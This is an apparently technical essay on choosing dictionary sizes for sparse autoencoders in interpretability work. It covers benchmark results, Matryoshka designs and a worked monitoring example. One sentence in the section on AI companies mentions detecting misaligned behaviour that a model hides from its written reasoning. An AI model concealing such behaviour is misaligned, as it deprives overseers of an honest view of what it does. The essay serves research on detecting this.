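If explanation scores measure what a network has learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers, training SAEs on the resulting activations, and scoring the explanations by fuzzing.

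For the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. For small models, the randomized versions scored lower. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell close to chance. Explanation scores can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but they may not distinguish learned concepts from structure already present in the text.

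A random network still maps occurrences of the same word to related activation vectors, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. In one randomized network, the examples that most strongly activated one latent all contained the word "tasks". The language model described the latent as representing nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs. That description sounds like a concept and predicts the activations well.

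In Gerasimov and colleagues' randomly initialized GPT-2, few latents were stable across runs, but latents could still get high detection scores. Stability and detection scores partly agreed in the trained network, where perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable latents as among unstable ones. A high detection score is therefore more convincing for a latent that also reappears across runs.

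Heap and colleagues found another difference when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Latents from randomized networks mostly had low entropy at every layer. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents responded to many different words while still having accurate explanations.

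These controls are also useful for comparing dictionary sizes. A larger dictionary has room for more latents that respond to a single word. These are easy to explain, so the average score could rise even if the dictionary captures no more learned concepts. Training an SAE of each size on a randomized copy of the network would show how much of the score doesn't depend on what the network learned. Comparing entropy across sizes would show whether the added latents are mostly single-word detectors.

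## Choosing for the task, with one size or several

The most direct way to choose a dictionary size is to test each candidate size on the task the SAE will be used for. For each of four common tasks, the table gives a test and a simple method to compare the SAE with.

| Job | Trial | Simple alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a known concept | Classify labelled texts using the best one or few latents | A linear probe trained on the same labels |
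| Find unknown concepts | Search without seeing a list of concepts that someone else drew up, then count how many turned up | Reading a sample of texts for the same length of time |
| Steer a model | Edit latents and measure both the intended change and the side effects | Prompting, or a direction computed from labelled examples |
| Trace a computation | Remove all but a few chosen latents and measure how much of the behaviour remains | The same test on the network's own neurons |

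To choose a dictionary for tracing a behaviour, an analyst can compare how many latents each one needs to account for 80 per cent of that behaviour. Suppose a language model scores "are" 4 points higher than "is" after a plural subject, and the gap disappears when every latent is removed. If restoring 30 latents brings back 3.2 points, those latents account for 80 per cent of the behaviour. Some of the behaviour may also depend on the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the analyst should measure that share too, because no latent explains it.

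### What happened as dictionaries grew

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built the standard collection of tests for SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They also tested Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million latents.

Some of the eight tests resemble practical jobs. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier is trained to tell professors from nurses on biased data where all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The test then switches off the latents most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. If accuracy on balanced data rises from 60 per cent to 75, and a classifier trained without the bias reaches 95, the score is 15/35, or 0.43. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents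 for one category and checks whether only that category's classifier gets worse. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing related ones, for instance making the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

| Test | Effect of a larger dictionary in most SAEs |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better |
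| Detecting a concept with one latent | Little difference |
| Absorption | Worse |
| SCR | Worse |
| TPP (Gemma Scope) | Worse |
| Removing knowledge of a subject (Gemma Scope) | Depends mainly on the layer |

The main exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which has a nested design. Its SCR scores generally improved with size, and its absorption got only slightly worse. The basic ReLU SAE also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although its scores remained the lowest.

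SCR scores may fall as dictionaries grow because the test switches off a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. But when Karvonen and colleagues varied that number from 5 to 500, the decline persisted in most designs. They suspect that splitting and absorption are the cause. Undertraining could also contribute, because every SAE got the same number of tokens, 500 million. By Gao and colleagues' rule, a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about five times as many.

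The best number of active latents (L0) also depended on the task. A low L0 often helped interpretability, while RAVEL and TPP scores were best at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, which someone with a single task doesn't need. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) selects L0 separately for concept detection and for RAVEL. It also tests a method that refines each code over several steps, using dictionaries of 16,000 to 524,000 latents. Concept detection peaked within the first few steps, whereas RAVEL scores generally improved with more steps.

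### Differences too small to trust

The evidence for some of these trends is weak. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On synthetic data with known concepts, SCR scores based on many latents were lower for SAEs that had recovered the concepts better.

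The audit did not cover the absorption test, which tests for one specific fault. The increase in absorption with width is therefore the strongest evidence here that a larger dictionary can do worse, and it agrees with the earlier experiments on first letters.

Chanin also ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the test's random seed. The results show how much two scores from single runs must differ before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

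| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Concept detection, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Concept detection, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

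If two widths score 0.72 and 0.74 on the five-dataset version of concept detection, the difference could be noise, but the same gap on the 113-dataset version would be well outside the noise.

These thresholds don't account for differences between training runs. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several tests, including the five-dataset version of concept detection, a different version scored best for each seed. A comparison of two neighbouring widths could easily have the same problem, so repeating the training matters more than repeating the tests.

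### When a linear probe is enough

A linear probe works directly on activation vectors and needs no dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. If labels exist, training a probe on them is simpler than training a dictionary and looking for a latent that matches them.

Karvonen and colleagues report that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. In one check on Pythia-1B, a probe on the full activation vector reached 94 per cent accuracy. On RAVEL, a method trained with labels scored 0.87, above the 0.706 that Chanin measured for the Gemma Scope SAE. But SAE latents clearly beat single entries of the activation vector, which scored 0.65 on concept detection in Gemma-2-2B. An SAE therefore makes concepts easier to find in a few units, though a probe on the whole vector has more information.

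Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, interpret the benchmark as showing that probes on raw activations often match or exceed SAEs when labels are available, which is a stronger claim than Karvonen and colleagues make. Martin-Linares and Ling think the clearest advantage of SAEs is finding unlabelled structure. Standard benchmarks give little guidance on what width to use for this, because their concept tests use concepts that someone already knew to look for.

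### Steering results that depend on the seed

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) shows how much luck can affect a steering comparison. It compares 15 dictionaries for steering a model of astronomical images. The simple baseline was a difference-in-means direction, which is the average activation vector under one condition minus the average under another. Every dictionary beat a random direction at the steering strength chosen in advance, but only two beat difference-in-means.

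With 2,048 latents, 32 of them active, three training runs recovered 62.8, 63.9 and 45.5 per cent of the intended effect. This spread is larger than the gap between the median dictionary and difference-in-means, and an analyst with one run per width could easily mistake it for an effect of width. Reconstruction quality didn't show which dictionary would steer best either. The dictionary with the best reconstruction left 2.3 per cent of the variance unexplained and recovered 53.5 per cent of the effect, while the one that steered best left 6.7 per cent unexplained and had 10.5 per cent of its latents alive.

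Jedryszek and Crook's experiments on Pythia-70M also linked having few live latents to better steering. Their weight penalty removed about 90 per cent of the latents and roughly doubled the rate of successful steering. They attribute the improvement to the loss of weak or redundant directions that would have interfered. The result is suggestive at best, because they tested steering only with 40 active latents and the penalty changed other things besides the dictionary's size.

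A steering trial should also measure side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) describes how to check for an effect of width by replacing dictionaries of 32,000 latents with ones of 128,000 while keeping the model, layers, texts and type of edit the same. Counting the other latents an edit disturbs could mislead here, because a larger dictionary has more latents to disturb. Changes in the model's output are easier to compare.

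### Training several sizes at once

Someone with several jobs may not want to settle on one size. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains dictionaries of several sizes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train the SAE to reconstruct each input several times, using a longer section of the list each time. These sections, which all start at the first latent, are called prefixes. The loss is

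L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL_aux

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone and L_aux is the auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. In the main experiment, m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the input without help from the rest, so they tend to learn broad concepts. Later latents can specialise.

The earlier example of absorption, with a general concept in 10 per cent of inputs and a specific one in 2 per cent, shows why this helps. Both concepts again have a strength of 1 and directions at right angles. The SAE has two latents, with the general one first, and its prefixes contain one and two latents. If the latents are separate, the one-latent prefix misses only the specific concept, for an average squared error of 0.02. If the specific latent has absorbed the general concept, the general latent is inactive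 on inputs with the specific concept, so the prefix misses both concepts there and the error is 0.04. Both latents together reconstruct the inputs perfectly in either case. An ordinary SAE therefore still benefits from absorption, but absorption increases the prefix error that a Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reduce.

The nested loss can also encourage hedging, because a short prefix is a dictionary that is too small. If the general latent leans towards the specific concept by an angle θ, the total error in this example is

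0.16 sin²θ + 0.02(1 − sin 2θ).

The first term is the error on inputs with only the general concept, counted once for each prefix, and the second is the one-latent prefix's error on inputs with both concepts. The total is lowest when the latent leans by about 7 degrees. In a dictionary with one latent and no second prefix, it would lean by about 13 degrees, as in Chanin and colleagues' experiment. In this case, nesting removes the absorption but leaves a mild mixture.

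### Gains and costs of nesting

In Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent on average to detect a word's first letter, and the ordinary SAE needed three.

Meta-SAEs trained on the decoder directions, a method Leask and colleagues also used, explained 42 per cent of the variance in the largest Matryoshka dictionary and 55 per cent in an ordinary one, so the nested latents shared less structure. But on models that play chess and Othello, the nested design had no clear advantage.

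Reconstruction was slightly worse, with an explained variance of 70 per cent instead of 72 at an L0 of 40. Bussmann and colleagues also compared five prefixes, from 2,304 to 36,864 latents, with five ordinary SAEs of the same sizes and similar sparsity. The ordinary SAEs explained more of the variance. The difference in how much the two kinds harmed the language model's predictions shrank as the prefixes got longer.

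Training took about 50 per cent longer with five prefixes. Training five separate SAEs of the same sizes would take about 81 per cent more compute than training the largest alone, if compute is proportional to width. The nested design therefore saves a modest amount of compute, and the stronger reason to use it is that it keeps broad latents in a large dictionary.

The user still has to choose the prefix sizes. Bussmann and colleagues found that using three prefixes instead of five improved the language model's predictions but increased absorption. Using ten instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made both predictions and interpretability worse. Giving more weight to the error of the longer prefixes moved the results back towards those of an ordinary SAE.

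Nesting does not stop latents from changing from run to run. Martin-Linares and Ling point out that the loss keeps early latents general but does not make different runs find the same ones. Choi and colleagues compared their method with six types of SAE, including the Matryoshka SAE. Their method's directions were 17.6 per cent more consistent across runs than the average of the six, and its activations were 35.9 per cent more consistent. Because these figures average over all six types, they don't show how much nesting helps or harms consistency.

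Martin-Linares and Ling tried to extract a reusable core from Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents. After each round of training, they kept the smallest set of early latents that accounted for 90 per cent of the estimated effect on the language model's predictions. They froze the encoder directions of these latents and retrained everything else. The cores from the last two of seven rounds had 197 latents in common. This is not a count of all stable latents, because they selected only from the core and the shortest prefix, favoured latents with a strong effect, and carried the selected latents' encoder directions over between rounds. An analyst who needs reproducible latents should measure reappearance rates separately for each prefix.

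### Merging after training

Another way to postpone the choice is to fit a large model and merge its parts afterwards. Jean-Patrick Baudry and colleagues proposed this for mixture models in 2010. They choose the number of Gaussian components with BIC, then merge the two components that cause the most ambiguity about where points belong, as measured by the entropy term from ICL. They repeat the merging until one cluster is left.

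Suppose a point belongs to three components with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Its entropy is 0.86. Merging the first two components gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and lowers the entropy to 0.20, which removes most of the ambiguity. The fitted distribution stays the same, because merging only changes which components count as one cluster. Successive mergers give the analyst a series of clusterings, from which to choose the one that suits the purpose.

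Hierarchical topic models combine several levels of detail in one model, as Matryoshka SAEs do. In hierarchical LDA, which David Blei and colleagues introduced in 2003, topics form a tree, and each document draws its words from the topics along one path from the root to a leaf. Many documents share the topics near the root, so these become general, while topics near the leaves become specific. The number of branches can grow with the data, but the user fixes the number of levels. A Matryoshka SAE has no such tree, so the order of its latents shows which ones belong to a shorter prefix, but not which specific latent falls under which general one.

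Girrbach and Akata merge the latents of an SAE into topics, and the user can pick any number of topics without retraining. They first learn a word distribution for each latent from the documents that activate it. They then turn each distribution into a vector by averaging the word embeddings of its most probable words, and group the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The word distribution of a merged topic is the average over its latents, weighted by each latent's average share in the collection. If two latents have average shares of 0.03 and 0.01, and the word "court" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.08 in them, its probability in the merged topic is (0.03 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.08)/0.04, or 0.05.

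Girrbach and Akata compared the merged topics with those of eight neural topic models on five text collections, from film reviews to tweets. A language model rated how closely each topic's top words were related and took an intruder test. With 50 topics, its average accuracy on the intruder test was highest for the merged topics, and Girrbach and Akata report more coherent topics without a loss of variety. The comparison left out ordinary LDA, which did well with human judges in Hoyle and colleagues' study. It also tested the coherence of words, so it does not show that a merged group of latents would work as a detector or for steering.

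Grouping latents by words suits text collections but may not suit every concept. For continuous concepts, Bhalla and colleagues' results favour grouping latents that activate together. Whichever measure the analyst uses, merging can repair splitting but cannot add a concept missing from the dictionary. Merging can also increase false alarms. If each of ten latents fires wrongly on 0.1 per cent of texts, a detector that combines them may fire wrongly on up to 1 per cent.

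### Choosing by task at AI companies

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

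For a full explanation, a dictionary would have to be close to complete, and nobody knows what size that requires. A monitor only has to catch the behaviour it is for, and an analyst can measure how often it does. The change in priorities makes dictionary size a more practical choice, but SAEs also have to compete with tools that have no dictionary, such as the natural language autoencoder. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

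### Two decisions from one sweep

Suppose an analyst wants to monitor a model's conversations for a broad concept, such as medical advice, and also to search for rare concepts that occur about once in 100,000 tokens. The analyst has trained SAEs of four widths, three times each, with L0 tuned for each task. The figures in the table are invented, but the trends match those in the studies above.

| | 4,096 latents | 16,384 | 65,536 | 262,144 |
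|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 4,000 | 16,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Explained variance | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Medical texts missed, best latent | 16% | 12% | 21% | 34% |
| Medical texts missed, best five latents | 10% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| Same, in the worst subgroup | 24% | 15% | 27% | 41% |
| Rare concepts found, average run | 2% | 8% | 31% | 62% |
| Rare concepts found, any of three runs | 4% | 14% | 44% | 80% |

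For the monitor, missed cases matter most. Miss rates can be compared across widths only at the same false-alarm rate, so the analyst sets each detector's threshold to give false alarms on 1 per cent of non-medical texts. The two middle widths have miss rates of 7 and 8 per cent. With 2,000 medical texts in the test, each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

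The analyst can choose between the two sizes by comparing their miss rates on subgroups. Suppose the worst subgroup is advice about medicines for children, with 200 texts, and the miss rate is 15 per cent with 16,384 latents and 27 per cent with the larger dictionary. The difference is about three standard errors, which favours 16,384 latents. In the larger dictionary, specific latents may have absorbed these cases. Because the analyst picked the worst subgroup after seeing the results, the difference needs confirming on new texts, including paraphrases and the languages and formats the monitor will be used on.

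If a linear probe trained on the same labels misses only 4 per cent of cases overall and 9 per cent in its worst subgroup, the analyst should use the probe as the monitor. The SAE can still help by revealing kinds of medical advice that the labels left out. An alarm that sounds when either the probe or the SAE responds would miss no more cases than the probe alone, but could sound falsely on up to 2 per cent of texts.

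The absence of one broad latent hardly matters for the search. The analyst lists 200 test concepts of about the right frequency, and the largest dictionary covers the most of them. The rule from Templeton and colleagues also supports choosing the largest dictionary, since it gives a less than even chance of finding a concept this rare with 60,000 live latents and a better than even chance with 180,000.

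Coverage doubled with the last increase in width, so the best size may lie beyond the range tested. Before going wider, the analyst should check that training included enough examples. In 500 million tokens, a concept this rare appears about 5,000 times. The analyst could also combine runs, since the three largest dictionaries together covered 80 per cent of the concepts. Three runs take about as much compute as one dictionary three times as wide, and the analyst can use the test list to check which covers more concepts.

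Reading 180,000 latents at one minute each would take 3,000 hours, so the analyst will need automatic labels to make a shortlist. The analyst should then check the labels and sensitivity of the rare latents on the shortlist, because averages over common latents reveal little about rare ones. Reappearance rates can help rank the shortlist but should not be a strict filter here, because a latent that appears in only one run may still represent a real concept.

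A Matryoshka SAE with 262,144 latents might serve both jobs, with a short prefix for the monitor and the full dictionary for the search. It belongs in the table as another candidate and has to pass the same tests.

### What to report with the chosen size

The analyst should report which widths they tried, how many latents were live, and how they set L0 at each width, along with the number of training tokens and runs for each. They should also state the rule they used to choose a width and whether they fixed it before seeing the results. Scores for the neighbouring widths and for the simple alternative should be included too, measured on data that wasn't used to make the choice.

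If the conclusion is about the network rather than the SAE, the analyst should repeat the main analysis with another dictionary size. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does this in studying how latents respond to changes of script, wording and meaning. On Gemma-3-27B, dictionaries with 16,000 and 262,000 latents gave nearly identical patterns, so the finding does not depend on which of the two sizes is used.

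For a monitor, the report should give the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, the results for each subgroup and how common the concept is in use. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations contains medical advice. Among a million conversations, the probe that misses 4 per cent would catch 960 of the 1,000 real cases but raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

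For a search, the report should include the list of test concepts, the rule for deciding that a latent matches a concept, and the share of the list found. The lower that share, the weaker the evidence from a failed search that a concept is absent. For example, an analyst might start by thinking a concept has an even chance of being present. If the search finds 80 per cent of such concepts, failing to find this one lowers the probability to about 17 per cent. With the 65,536-latent dictionaries, which found 44 per cent in three runs, the probability would still be about 36 per cent.
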